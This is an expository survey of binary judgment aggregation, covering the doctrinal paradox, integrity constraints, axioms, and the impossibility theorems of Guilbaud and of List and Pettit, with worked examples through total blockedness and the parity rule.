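# Binary judgment aggregation: unanimity, collective rationality and dictatorship from the first theorems to Grandi and Endriss and beyond

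## The problem of combining yes/no judgments on connected questions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes/no answers to several questions into a single set of answers. It is a branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. It also draws on logic because the questions are connected, meaning that a person's answer to one limits what they can consistently answer to the others. Voting on connected questions separately can give the group contradictory answers even when each member's answers are consistent. This cannot happen with unconnected questions, because any combination of answers to them is consistent.

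The standard example comes from law. Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. They have to decide whether there was a valid contract (call this proposition p), whether the defendant did what the contract forbade (q), and whether the defendant is liable. The law makes a defendant liable exactly when both conditions hold, so the third question is whether "p and q", written p∧q, is true. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, gave the judges these views, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

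| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p∧q) | As a string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 111 |
| Judge 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 010 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |

Each judge applies the law correctly. Judges 2 and 3 each find one condition missing and so find no liability. Yet a court that votes question by question declares that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable. This happens because a different pair of judges forms each majority. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract, judges 1 and 2 find a breach, and judges 2 and 3 find no liability. Only judge 1 finds both conditions met, so the other two outvote judge 1 on liability.

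The problem also arises outside the law. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) have three experts judge whether greenhouse gases will pass a certain concentration by 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will be free of ice. The experts answer 111, 100 and 010 (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each set of answers is coherent, but the majority answers 110, which accepts the first two claims and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Numerical estimates raise the same problem. In another of their examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates of the first two multiply to 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. Yes/no questions are the simplest case of this wider problem and have the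 most developed theory. That theory began when List and Pettit (2002) proved that the difficulty extends well beyond majority voting.

### Two notations

One approach, surveyed in *Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, 2016), represents such problems with logical formulas. An *agenda* is a finite set of formulas that contains the negation of each of its members (double negations cancel). The court's agenda is {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p∧q, ¬(p∧q)}, where ¬ means "not". Each person submits a *judgment set*, the set of agenda formulas they accept. A judgment set is *complete* if it contains at least one formula from every pair of a formula and its negation, and *consistent* if some assignment of true and false to the basic letters makes all its members true. Judge 2's set is {¬p, q, ¬(p∧q)}, which is complete and consistent. The majority's set, {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}, is complete and never contains both a formula and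 its negation, but it is inconsistent because ¬(p∧q) is false whenever p and q are both true.

The other notation gives the questions no internal logical structure and states the connections between them separately. *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* (Grandi and Endriss, 2013) uses m *issues*, numbered 1 to m. A *ballot* is a string of m digits, one answer per issue, and a *profile* is the list of everyone's ballots. A *constraint* (their term is "integrity constraint") is a formula built from the letters p₁, …, pₘ, one for each issue, and a ballot is *rational* if it makes the constraint true. The same constraint applies to the individuals and to the group, whereas researchers in belief merging, a neighbouring field of computer science, usually impose it only on the merged result.

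To translate the court case, write the three unnegated formulas in a row and read every judgment set as a string. A judge is free to answer p and q in any of four ways, and each way settles p∧q. The consistent sets are therefore 000, 010, 100 and 111. The remaining strings, 001, 011, 101 and 110, correspond to inconsistent sets. A constraint that is true of exactly the first four is

p₁∧p₂ ↔ p₃,

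where ↔ means "if and only if". The letter p₃ has no inner structure now, and the link between liability and its conditions has moved out of the formula and into the constraint. Lawyers may find this the more natural version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* also gives liability a letter of its own, r, and treats (p∧q) ↔ r as the legal doctrine that every judge respects.

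Some problems fit the second notation much better. Suppose a committee votes on three projects and has money for at most two. The constraint is ¬(p₁∧p₂∧p₃), and every ballot except 111 is rational. Three members vote 110, 101 and 011. Each project has two supporters out of three, so the majority funds all three and exceeds the budget. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi 2018) gives these ballots. No issue here is a conclusion determined by the others, so the example shows that the problem can arise without a redundant question like the third one in the court case.

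*Succinctness of Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and colleagues, 2016) gives a recipe for turning any constraint Γ that at least one ballot satisfies into an agenda of formulas. The recipe starts from one rational ballot. For each issue j marked 0 on that ballot, the agenda contains pⱼ∧Γ and its negation; for each issue marked 1, it contains pⱼ∨¬Γ and its negation. In the budget problem, starting from 000 gives the agenda p₁∧Γ, p₂∧Γ, p₃∧Γ and their negations. Accepting the first two and rejecting the third is consistent, because p₁ and p₂ can be true while p₃ is false. Accepting all three is inconsistent, because together the formulas require all three projects and also the budget limit that excludes them. The recipe works in general because any judgment set that differs from the chosen ballot contains a formula that entails Γ, and once Γ holds, each agenda formula is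 equivalent to its pⱼ.

The two notations can express exactly the same problems, and a theorem in one has a counterpart in the other. However, Endriss and his co-authors show that, if a well-known conjecture in complexity theory is true, some short agendas have no equivalent constraint of comparable length. Constraints, on the other hand, make ballots easier to check, because one only has to substitute the digits, whereas testing a set of formulas for consistency is computationally hard in general.

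Rankings fit the same mould. Let three voters rank options a, b and c without ties, and ask three questions: is a better than b, is b better than c, is a better than c? A ranking answers all of them, but two of the eight strings are not rankings. The string 110 puts a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle, and 001 is the same cycle run backwards. The constraint that removes them expresses transitivity:

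(p₁∧p₂ → p₃) ∧ (¬p₁∧¬p₂ → ¬p₃).

Six strings remain, one for each ordering of three options. Endriss's voters Ann, Bob and Chloé rank the options a-b-c, c-a-b and b-c-a. Their ballots are 111, 100 and 010, the same strings that the judges submitted in the contract case, so the majority outcome is again 110. This is the Condorcet paradox, an old problem in voting theory.

### Rules, collective rationality and paradox

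An *aggregation rule* is a function F that assigns one collective ballot to every profile. The majority rule, for an odd number n of individuals, accepts an issue when at least (n+1)/2 of them accept it. Grandi and Endriss define a rule on all profiles, including those in which some ballots break the constraint. Much of the earlier literature allowed only rational profiles and made a rational outcome part of the definition. Grandi explains the change as a way to separate the description of a rule from its behaviour under a given constraint. Most of the later results are obtained by holding the rule fixed and varying the constraint.

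A rule is *collectively rational* with respect to a constraint if its outcome satisfies the constraint whenever every individual ballot does. Such a rule is also said to preserve, or "lift", the constraint. If any ballot violates the constraint, the definition requires nothing of the rule. In work on agendas, the same phrase describes a rule whose collective judgment set is always complete and consistent, which is the same idea with the agenda fixed in advance.

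Grandi and Endriss then define a *paradox* as a triple (F, B, IC) of a rule, a profile and a constraint such that every ballot in B satisfies IC but the outcome F(B) does not. In the court case, F is the majority rule, B is the profile (111, 010, 100) and IC is the constraint p₁∧p₂ ↔ p₃. Changing any one of them can remove the paradox. If judge 3 had voted 000, the majority outcome would have been 010, which is rational. If the rule had been to copy judge 1's ballot, the outcome would have been 111, which is also rational. If the only constraint had been p₁∨p₂, that at least one of the two conditions holds, then all three ballots and the majority outcome 110 would have satisfied it.

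The last of these variations means that no outcome is paradoxical in itself. In the budget example the committee ends up with 111, a package that nobody voted for. Some political scientists count that as a paradox of multiple elections. On Grandi and Endriss's definition, it is a paradox only if a constraint excludes 111, as the budget limit does. Grandi points out that such a constraint exists whenever the outcome matches nobody's ballot, because the formula "the ballot is one of those submitted" is then true of every individual and false of the group, though there may be no reason to care about that formula.

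### Axioms

Social choice theorists compare rules by *axioms*, which here are properties that one might want a rule to have. A rule satisfies an axiom on a set of profiles if the condition holds for every profile in that set. An issue's *column* is the list of answers that the individuals give to it, read down the table of ballots.

*Unanimity* requires that if all individuals give the same answer on an issue, the group gives that answer too. If the committee's ballots are 110, 101 and 100, the group must fund project 1. In the contract case, no issue gets a unanimous answer, so the axiom has no effect there. Some authors use a weaker version that applies only when all individuals submit identical ballots.

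*Independence* requires that if an issue has the same column in two profiles, it receives the same collective answer in both. The majority rule satisfies this, but a court that votes only on p and q and then deduces liability does not. Suppose the ballots are 111, 010 and 100 in one profile and 111, 000 and 000 in another, so that the column for liability is 1, 0, 0 in both. The court accepts both conditions in the first profile and declares the defendant liable, but rejects both in the second and declares the defendant not liable.

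*Issue-neutrality* requires that two issues with the same column in a profile receive the same collective answer. Suppose the committee requires two votes for projects 1 and 2 and three votes for project 3, and the ballots are 101, 101 and 010. Projects 1 and 3 have the same two supporters, but only project 1 passes, so the rule violates the axiom.

*Domain-neutrality* requires that two issues receive opposite collective answers if they have opposite columns, meaning that each person accepts exactly one of them. Projects 1 and 2 in the profile just given have opposite columns, and the majority rule accepts the first and rejects the second, as required. A rule that funds a project only when everybody wants it rejects both, so it violates domain-neutrality. It satisfies issue-neutrality because it treats all issues alike, even though it favours "no" over "yes".

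*Systematicity* is independence together with equal treatment of all propositions on the agenda, including negated ones. So in the court case, if judges 1 and 3 acting alone can make the court accept p, they can also make it accept ¬q, whatever the rest of the profile looks like. In the language of ballots, this equal treatment covers both issue-neutrality and domain-neutrality, but a rule that is neutral for formulas may have no exact equivalent for ballots. For example, the rule that accepts a formula exactly when everyone accepts it is neutral as Endriss defines the term, because it applies the same standard to p and ¬p and accepts neither when the judges disagree. A ballot must contain a 0 or a 1 for every issue, so the nearest equivalent enters 0 in that case. This counts as a "no", which is why the corresponding rule failed domain-neutrality above.

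*Anonymity* requires that permuting the individuals does not change the outcome. If judges 2 and 3 exchange ballots, the majority outcome is still 110. A five-member panel that decides by majority but gives its chair three votes violates the axiom, because the chair can carry an issue with any one ally, but two other members cannot carry it on their own.

*Monotonicity* requires that additional support for an accepted issue never cause its rejection. If the group accepts an issue in one profile, it must also accept it in any profile where all the original supporters and at least one more person accept it. It is hard to think of a rule in actual use that violates this. An artificial example is the parity rule, which accepts an issue when an odd number of individuals do. With three individuals, one supporter is enough for acceptance, but adding a second leads to rejection.

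The majority rule with an odd number of voters satisfies every axiom on this list, yet it produced a paradox in each of the examples above. A *dictatorship* copies the same individual's ballot in every profile. It satisfies every axiom except anonymity, and it never violates a constraint, because its outcome is always a rational individual's ballot. A generalised dictatorship, which may copy a different individual in each profile, never violates a constraint either, for the same reason. Ruling out dictators is a much weaker requirement than anonymity. The panel with the three-vote chair violates anonymity but has no dictator, since the four other members can together outvote the chair.

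An axiom can hold on the rational profiles and fail on the full set, so a claim that a rule satisfies an axiom should specify which profiles it covers. Grandi and Endriss illustrate this with two issues and the constraint p₂ → p₁, which means that anyone who accepts issue 2 must also accept issue 1. Their rule decides issue 1 by majority, and accepts issue 2 if a majority supports it and the group has accepted issue 1. On the full set of profiles, this rule violates independence. With the ballots 11, 11 and 00 the group accepts issue 2, but with 01, 01 and 00 it rejects issue 2, although the individual judgments on issue 2 are the same. The second profile is not rational, because the ballot 01 violates the constraint. When every ballot is rational, a majority for issue 2 guarantees a majority for issue 1, so the rule reduces to majority voting on each issue, which is independent.

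### Clauses and minimally inconsistent sets

The constraints themselves also need a vocabulary. A *literal* is an issue letter or its negation, such as p₁ or ¬p₃. A *clause* is an "or" of literals, and a *k-clause* is a clause with at most k of them. Every constraint is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses. The budget limit is the single clause ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨¬p₃: at least one project goes unfunded. The court's constraint breaks into three clauses,

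(¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃) ∧ (¬p₃∨p₁) ∧ (¬p₃∨p₂).

A clause excludes exactly one combination of answers to the issues in it. The first clause excludes a contract and a breach without liability, and the other two exclude liability without a contract and liability without a breach. The majority outcome 110 violates only the first clause, so the same three ballots would produce the paradox even if the law made the defendant liable whenever there was a contract and a breach but did not rule out other grounds for liability.

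In agenda notation, the matching concept is a *minimally inconsistent* set of formulas, which is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. The majority's judgment set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} is an example, since any two of its members can be true together. Apart from the trivial pairs of a formula and its own negation, the only others in the court's agenda are {p∧q, ¬p} and {p∧q, ¬q}. These three sets correspond one to one to the three clauses. Minimality matters because adding unnecessary letters to clauses can make a constraint appear to concern more issues than it does. For example, the clause ¬p₃∨p₁ concerns two issues, but it is equivalent to the conjunction of ¬p₃∨p₁∨p₂ and ¬p₃∨p₁∨¬p₂, which mentions three.

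Grandi also uses minimally inconsistent sets in another translation from agendas to ballots, which gives a formula and its negation an issue each, so the court has six issues. One group of clauses requires a judge to accept at least one formula from every pair. A second group forbids a judge to accept all the members of any minimally inconsistent set. The strings are twice as long, but the translation extends easily to people who abstain on some questions, by dropping the first group of clauses. The contract case violates a clause with three literals in both translations. The Condorcet paradox and the overspent budget also violate clauses with three literals, and Grandi noticed that the constraints behind the classical paradoxes of majority voting all contain a clause with at least three.

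## From court cases to the first impossibility theorem, 1952 to 2002

Lawyers, mathematicians and economists each discovered the problem in the contract case, mostly without knowing of one another. In 1921 the Italian jurist Roberto Vacca pointed out that a court can reach opposite verdicts from the same opinions, depending on whether it counts votes on the separate questions or on the final result. His essay had little effect, and *The forgotten Roberto Vacca* (2018) had to rely on a nephew for the facts of his life. Spector drew attention to the essay in 2009, as List notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009). An English translation, *Individual opinions and collective deliberations*, appeared in 2013.

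### Guilbaud's theorem

The first theorem grew out of work on rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a result about rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He showed that one voter's preferences always prevail if the rule puts a above b whenever every voter does, and if the group's comparison of a and b depends only on how the voters compare those two. Arrow lectured on this in June 1952 at the Paris institute where the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud worked. According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, a French journal printed the lecture and a long paper by Guilbaud in the same issue.

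In *Theories of the General Interest, and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, Guilbaud (1952) returned to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, who had broken opinions down into yes/no answers and settled each question by majority. Guilbaud called any case in which this method produces a forbidden combination of answers a "Condorcet effect", whether or not the questions concern rankings. He then looked for rules that avoid the effect under every possible logical connection between the questions. In terms of ballots, he wanted a rule that decides each issue from the votes on that issue alone, uses the same procedure for all issues, and preserves every constraint. He proved that only dictatorships meet these conditions.

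The proof examines which coalitions of voters are *winning*, meaning that the group sides with the coalition whenever all its members give one answer and everyone else gives the other. Suppose the constraint is p₁ ↔ ¬p₂, the members of a coalition U accept issue 1 and reject issue 2, and everyone else does the reverse. The group's answers to the two issues must also be opposite, so either U gets its way on both or its opponents do. Therefore, exactly one of any coalition and its complement is winning.

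Now let the constraint be p₁ → p₂. Suppose a winning coalition accepts issue 1, and the same people plus a few others accept issue 2. The group accepts issue 1, so it must accept issue 2. A winning coalition therefore stays winning when it gains members.

Guilbaud called any rule with these two properties a majority rule "in the broad sense", and showed that such rules never produce a contradiction between two questions. They are more varied than one might expect. With seven voters, A to G, let the winning coalitions be the trios

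ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

and every larger coalition that contains one of them. No assignment of voting weights reproduces this rule. Each trio would need more than half of the total weight, so the seven together would need more than three and a half times the total. But each voter belongs to exactly three trios, so their weights add up to only three times the total.

With three issues, the group can again violate a constraint that every voter satisfies. Suppose the constraint is ¬(p₁∧p₂∧p₃), and that voters A, B and C accept issue 1, A, D and E accept issue 2, and B, D and F accept issue 3. No voter belongs to all three trios, so every ballot is rational. But each trio is a winning coalition, so the group accepts all three issues. The same construction works for any three winning coalitions without a common member. A rule that preserves every constraint must therefore ensure that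 any three winning coalitions have a member in common.

This is enough to single out one voter. If U and V are winning coalitions, their overlap wins too. Otherwise the complement of the overlap would win, and no voter belongs to U, V and that complement. Since the number of voters is finite, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition, M, and it has at least one member. If M had more than one member, no member could win alone, because every winning coalition contains all of M. The coalition of everyone except that member would then win, but it does not contain all of M either. Hence M is a single voter, and every coalition that includes this voter wins.

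Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties an *ultrafilter*. Eckert and Monjardet (2009), in *Guilbaud's Theorem*, identify the argument as the first use of ultrafilters in social choice theory, although Guilbaud avoided the word. He later explained that he had found the allusion "too pompous" and that the concept was meant for infinite sets. Fishburn noticed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, Arrow's conclusion can fail.

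Guilbaud also tried relaxing his assumptions. Neither allowing more than two answers to a question nor using different procedures for different questions avoided dictatorship. For the yes/no case, Eckert and Monjardet give a short reason why varying the procedure fails. Under the constraint p₁ ↔ p₂, each voter must give both issues the same answer, and so must the rule. If the rule decides the issues separately, the same coalitions must therefore win on both. The remaining assumption was that the rule must respect every conceivable connection between questions, and Guilbaud thought the real problem was how to weaken it. A committee usually faces one particular set of connected questions, and his theorem does not settle whether that set alone forces a dictator.

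Few people took the problem up. Arrow praised the paper in 1963, but the English translation of 1966 replaced its first thirteen and last twenty-five pages with short summaries. Monjardet reports that English-language authors cited it mainly for its formula for the limiting probability of a majority cycle among three options as the number of voters grows (about 8.8 per cent). Eckert and Monjardet doubt that language was the only barrier, since even the partial translation attracted little notice.

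### Economic theory and the courts

In 1975 the economist Robert Wilson asked whether Arrow's restrictions also apply to aggregating things other than preferences. Grandi credits him with the first general study of binary aggregation. Wilson proved several impossibility results for independent rules, one of which generalises Arrow's theorem. If we write rankings without ties as ballots, Arrow's requirement that the group's comparison of a and b depend only on the voters' comparisons of a and b becomes independence, and his requirement about unanimous preferences becomes unanimity.

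Rubinstein and Fishburn extended Wilson's framework in 1986 by letting individuals choose elements of certain vector spaces. Ballots are a special case, because adding two strings digit by digit, with 1+1 = 0, gives another string. For three people, the parity rule adds the ballots in this way. Suppose each ballot must contain an even number of 1s, and the ballots are 110, 101 and 011. The majority outcome, 111, violates this constraint, but the parity outcome, 000, satisfies it. The parity outcome always will, because the sum of such ballots has an even number of 1s. So even when the majority rule can violate a constraint, another independent rule may be guaranteed to satisfy it.

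In a separate paper of the same year, Fishburn and Rubinstein studied classifications. Each individual sorts at least three objects into classes, which amounts to answering, for every pair, whether the two belong together. In *A Logical Tour of Judgment Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2014) restates their result that if the rule is independent and respects unanimous answers, there is a fixed set of individuals, an oligarchy, such that the group puts two objects together exactly when everyone in that set does. Majority voting can produce an incoherent classification even with three objects x, y and z. If three individuals answer, in order, whether x belongs with y, y with z, and x with z, the ballots 111, 100 and 010 are all coherent, but the majority outcome, 110, puts x with y and y with z while separating x from z.

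In a different discussion, Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 study of courts compared two ways of deciding a case, voting on the issues and voting on the verdict, and showed that the two can disagree. This conflict later became known as the *doctrinal paradox*. As List observes, neither Vacca nor Kornhauser and Sager explicitly made the more general point that the majority's judgments on all the questions, taken together, are inconsistent.

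The political philosopher Philip Pettit took that step in 2001, under the name *discursive dilemma*. Mongin (2018) explains in *Judgment Aggregation* that once the question is whether a whole set of judgments is consistent, the distinction between premises and conclusions no longer matters, and a theorist can treat all propositions alike. This made a general theory easier to build, though Mongin adds that the simplification may be questionable in law.

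An example from List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, shows how far apart the two voting methods can be. The employees of a firm that they own themselves consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable:

| | Serious danger | Effective device | Bearable loss | Give up the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
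| Employee 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Employee 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Employee 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A vote on the three reasons commits the firm to a sacrifice that every employee opposes. A group cannot avoid the problem by voting on one question at a time. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, its earlier decisions bear on the answer.

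List and Pettit knew Arrow's theorem and the legal literature, but their paper does not cite Guilbaud, Wilson, or Rubinstein and Fishburn. This is understandable, since Vacca had written in Italian and Guilbaud in French, and the economists had written about attributes and vectors, topics that a reader interested in courts had little reason to look into. Historians of the field still disagree about Guilbaud's place in it. List counts him among the "informal precursors", whereas Mongin holds that he was the first to prove a judgment aggregation theorem. Mongin's description seems fairer, because although Guilbaud called his reasoning intuitive, his argument about winning coalitions contains every step a proof needs.

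### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit fixed a single small agenda and asked whether any rule like majority voting could handle it. Let the agenda contain p, q, p∧q and their negations, and let there be at least two individuals. Their theorem is that no aggregation rule has all of the following properties:

- it accepts every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets (*universal domain*);
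- its outcome is always complete and consistent;
- it is anonymous;
- it is systematic.

Their own wording also requires the outcome to be *deductively closed*, meaning that it contains every agenda formula that follows from its members. They need this because they call a set consistent if it does not contain both a formula and its negation, and {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} meets that definition. Under the usual definition of consistency, a complete and consistent set is automatically closed.

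For the proof, suppose that a rule has all four properties. By systematicity, the group's decision on a formula depends only on which individuals accept it, and in the same way for every formula. By anonymity, only the number of those individuals matters. If two formulas have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or reject both.

If the number n of individuals is even, suppose half accept p and the other half accept ¬p. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. Endriss points out that a tie on one question is enough, so this case does not need p∧q.

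Ties cannot occur when n is odd, so the proof needs a different profile. Let (n−1)/2 individuals accept both p and q, one accept only p, one accept only q, and the remaining (n−3)/2 accept neither. Then (n−1)/2 + 1 = (n+1)/2 individuals accept p, and the same number accept q. Everyone outside the first group accepts ¬(p∧q), which is also 1 + 1 + (n−3)/2 = (n+1)/2 individuals. The three formulas have equal support, so the group accepts all of them or none. If it accepts all, its judgments are inconsistent. If it accepts none, then by completeness it must accept ¬p, ¬q and p∧q, which is also inconsistent, so no such rule exists.

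For n = 3 the profile is the contract case. Each of p, q and ¬(p∧q) has two supporters, and each of their negations has one. The majority rule accepts p, q and ¬(p∧q). A rule that accepts whatever a minority accepts would choose ¬p, ¬q and p∧q. A rule that requires unanimity accepts nothing, so it avoids inconsistency only by being incomplete.

For n = 5, two judges accept both conditions and one accepts neither:

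| | p | q | p∧q | ¬(p∧q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Supporters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Changing the threshold does not help. If a formula needs four supporters, the group accepts none of the six formulas. If it needs only two, the group accepts all six, including both p and ¬p.

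### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility depends heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit themselves called demanding. They wondered whether the result would still hold if only formulas with the same grammatical structure had to be treated equally. Mongin sees little reason to accept systematicity except that many voting rules satisfy it, and later theorists mostly worked with independence alone. The theorem does not rule out a court voting on p and q and deducing the rest, a procedure that is anonymous, complete and consistent.

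The theorem also does not apply to rules that have no dictator but are not anonymous, such as the rule of the five-member panel whose chair has three votes. Suppose the chair accepts only p, one member accepts both p and q, and the other three accept only q. Then p and q each get four of the seven votes and p∧q gets one, so the panel reaches the familiar contradiction of accepting p and q but rejecting p∧q. The theorem also has no unanimity condition. Later results used one when they replaced anonymity with the weaker requirement that there be no dictator.

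The impossibility also depends on universal domain. List and Pettit cite List's result for an odd number of people who can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes stands to one side of everyone who answers no. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the majority outcome is that person's ballot. For instance, if five judges on the contract agenda submit 111, 111, 100, 100 and 000, the outcome is 100, the third judge's ballot. Guilbaud had found a similar escape for rankings. When a committee chooses between spending 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, a member who likes the lowest figure best is unlikely to prefer the highest to the middle one. If all the members' rankings follow the order of the figures in this way, majority voting produces no cycle. Such agreement may be common in budget debates, but without it majority voting is not guaranteed to give a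 consistent outcome.

Finally, the theorem covers only one kind of agenda. List notes that p∨q or p→q can replace p∧q, because ¬(p∨q) is equivalent to ¬p∧¬q and ¬(p→q) to p∧¬q, so the same proof applies with some formulas negated. But an agenda of pairwise comparisons between three options contains no such compound formula, and neither does an agenda of three projects with a budget for two. Majority voting fails on both, and the theorem does not show whether every other anonymous and systematic rule must also fail on them.

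## Which sets of questions force a dictator, 2002 to 2010

Guilbaud's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible connection between questions, and List and Pettit's concerns agendas that contain p, q and p∧q. A committee with its own list of questions cannot use either theorem to determine whether it can find an acceptable rule. Between 2002 and 2010, several theorists fixed the properties that a rule must have and asked which agendas then allow only dictatorships.

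Most of the new theorems required unanimity, independence and collective rationality on every profile of rational ballots. These conditions don't require a rule to be anonymous or to treat all questions alike. A rule may, for instance, demand a larger majority to find a breach than to find a valid contract. The new theorems therefore cover many rules that List and Pettit's does not. Their conditions are also the closest counterparts of Arrow's, which made it possible to ask whether his theorem was a special case.

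The first answer came from a 2002 manuscript about voting rules that nobody can manipulate by misreporting a preference. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, restated it for yes/no questions. They also required monotonicity. Dietrich and List (2005) and Dokow and Holzman (2010) independently showed how to do without monotonicity. Dietrich and List's paper, *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, was published in a journal in 2007. Dokow and Holzman had presented their theorem, which appears in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, at a congress in Marseille in July 2004. Only Dokow and Holzman proved that their condition on the agenda was the weakest possible.

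Meanwhile, Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, had found that independence (which they call being "local") can lead to dictatorship even without systematicity. Dokow and Holzman point out that this result needs a stronger condition on the agenda than theirs. But some of the early theorems also did not assume unanimity, so the later ones do not simply replace them. Mongin counts Pauly and van Hees's theorem among the early results that do not reduce to the later theorem.

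### Chains of conditional entailment

The condition in all these papers concerns how an answer to one issue can force an answer to another. An *answer* is a yes or a no to one issue, so an agenda with three issues has six answers. The contract agenda {p, q, p∧q} has the answers p, q, p∧q and their negations, which the braces omit for brevity.

An answer a *conditionally entails* an answer b if some minimally inconsistent set contains a and, as a different member, the negation of b. Anyone who accepts a and the remaining members of the set must accept b. Because the set is minimally inconsistent, the remaining members do not entail b without a. In the set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)}, for example, p conditionally entails p∧q, given q, because a judge who accepts p and q must accept p∧q. Similarly, p conditionally entails ¬q, given ¬(p∧q), because a judge who accepts p and ¬(p∧q) must reject q. If the set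 has only two members, a entails b without any further assumption, as when p∧q entails p.

The three minimally inconsistent sets of the contract agenda (leaving out the pairs of a formula and its own negation) produce ten conditional entailments:

| Answer | Conditionally entails |
|---|---|
| p | p∧q, ¬q |
| q | p∧q, ¬p |
| p∧q | p, q |
| ¬p | ¬(p∧q) |
| ¬q | ¬(p∧q) |
| ¬(p∧q) | ¬p, ¬q |

Each entailment can be drawn as an arrow from one answer to another. An agenda is *totally blocked* if one can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows, including from an answer to its own negation. Nehring and Puppe introduced the term, and Dietrich and List call much the same property path-connectedness. The steps in such a chain may rely on assumptions that contradict each other, so the chain is not an argument that one person could make from start to finish.

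The contract agenda is not totally blocked. Some arrows lead from a yes to a no, but none leads from a no to a yes, so there is no path from ¬p back to p. This allows a rule without a dictator, in which the group accepts a proposition only if everyone accepts it. Everyone accepts p∧q exactly when everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q, so the group's answers are always consistent. On the judges' ballots 111, 010 and 100, the outcome is 000.

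Few courts would want this rule, since a single judge can prevent a finding on either condition. Yet Dokow and Holzman report that every independent and unanimous rule on the contract agenda is an oligarchy, meaning that it accepts a proposition exactly when all members of some fixed group accept it. They add that every agenda of three issues in which the first two are free and the third is a function of them has a non-dictatorial rule that is independent and unanimous. They suggest that this may explain why List and Pettit had to assume systematicity. The rule that requires everyone's agreement is anonymous and independent, and only systematicity excludes it, because the rule makes a yes harder to obtain than a no.

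### A fourth question

Suppose the court must also decide whether at least one of the two conditions holds, p∨q. The judges can hold the same four combinations of views as before, and their ballots are now 0000, 0101, 1001 and 1111, with the issues in the order p, q, p∧q, p∨q. The answers to p and q settle the fourth question, but an independent rule must decide it from the votes on that question alone, and its answer must be consistent with the others.

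The rule that requires everyone's agreement now fails. The three judges in the contract case submit 1111, 0101 and 1001. They all accept p∨q but agree on nothing else, so the outcome is 0001. The court finds that at least one of the conditions p and q holds, but rejects both.

Dokow and Holzman state that this agenda is totally blocked and leave the check to the reader. One chain passes through all eight answers and returns to its start:

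| Answer | Given | Entails |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | p∧q |
| p∧q | nothing further | p∨q |
| p∨q | ¬p | q |
| q | ¬(p∧q) | ¬p |
| ¬p | ¬q | ¬(p∨q) |
| ¬(p∨q) | nothing further | ¬(p∧q) |
| ¬(p∧q) | p | ¬q |
| ¬q | p∨q | p |

The last row leads from a no to a yes, which was impossible on the contract agenda. The new question, whether at least one condition holds, makes this possible because someone who answers yes to it and denies the second condition must accept the first. The proof below uses this chain to show that every rule with the required properties has a dictator.

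Voting on the law has a similar effect. If the judges assume that the defendant is liable exactly when both conditions hold, the agenda is the same as in the contract case. Pettit's more general version of the problem treats the legal rule as a further proposition that the group may accept or reject. Mongin shows that the resulting agenda {p, q, r, r ↔ (p∧q)}, where r is liability, is totally blocked. Someone who denies that there was a contract and denies liability must accept the legal rule, because both sides of the biconditional are then false. Someone who accepts the rule and both conditions must accept liability, and someone who accepts liability and the rule must accept that there was a contract. These three steps lead from ¬p to p. A court that applies settled law can therefore avoid a dictator more easily than an assembly that votes on the law as well as the facts.

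### The parity exception

Some totally blocked agendas still permit a rule without a dictator. One example is {p, q, p↔q}, where p↔q means that p and q have the same truth value. Its rational ballots are 001, 010, 100 and 111, exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s, so the answers to any two questions determine the third. Thus p entails q given p↔q, and it entails ¬q given ¬(p↔q). The same reasoning gives arrows in both directions between any two answers to different questions, so the agenda is totally blocked.

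Three judges can nevertheless use the parity rule, which accepts a proposition when an odd number of them accept it. Suppose they submit 111, 100 and 010. Two accept p, two accept q and one accepts p↔q, so the outcome is 001. This is rational, whereas the majority outcome, 110, is not. The parity rule always gives a rational outcome here because the rational ballots are those with an odd number of 1s, and adding three of them digit by digit modulo 2 gives another.

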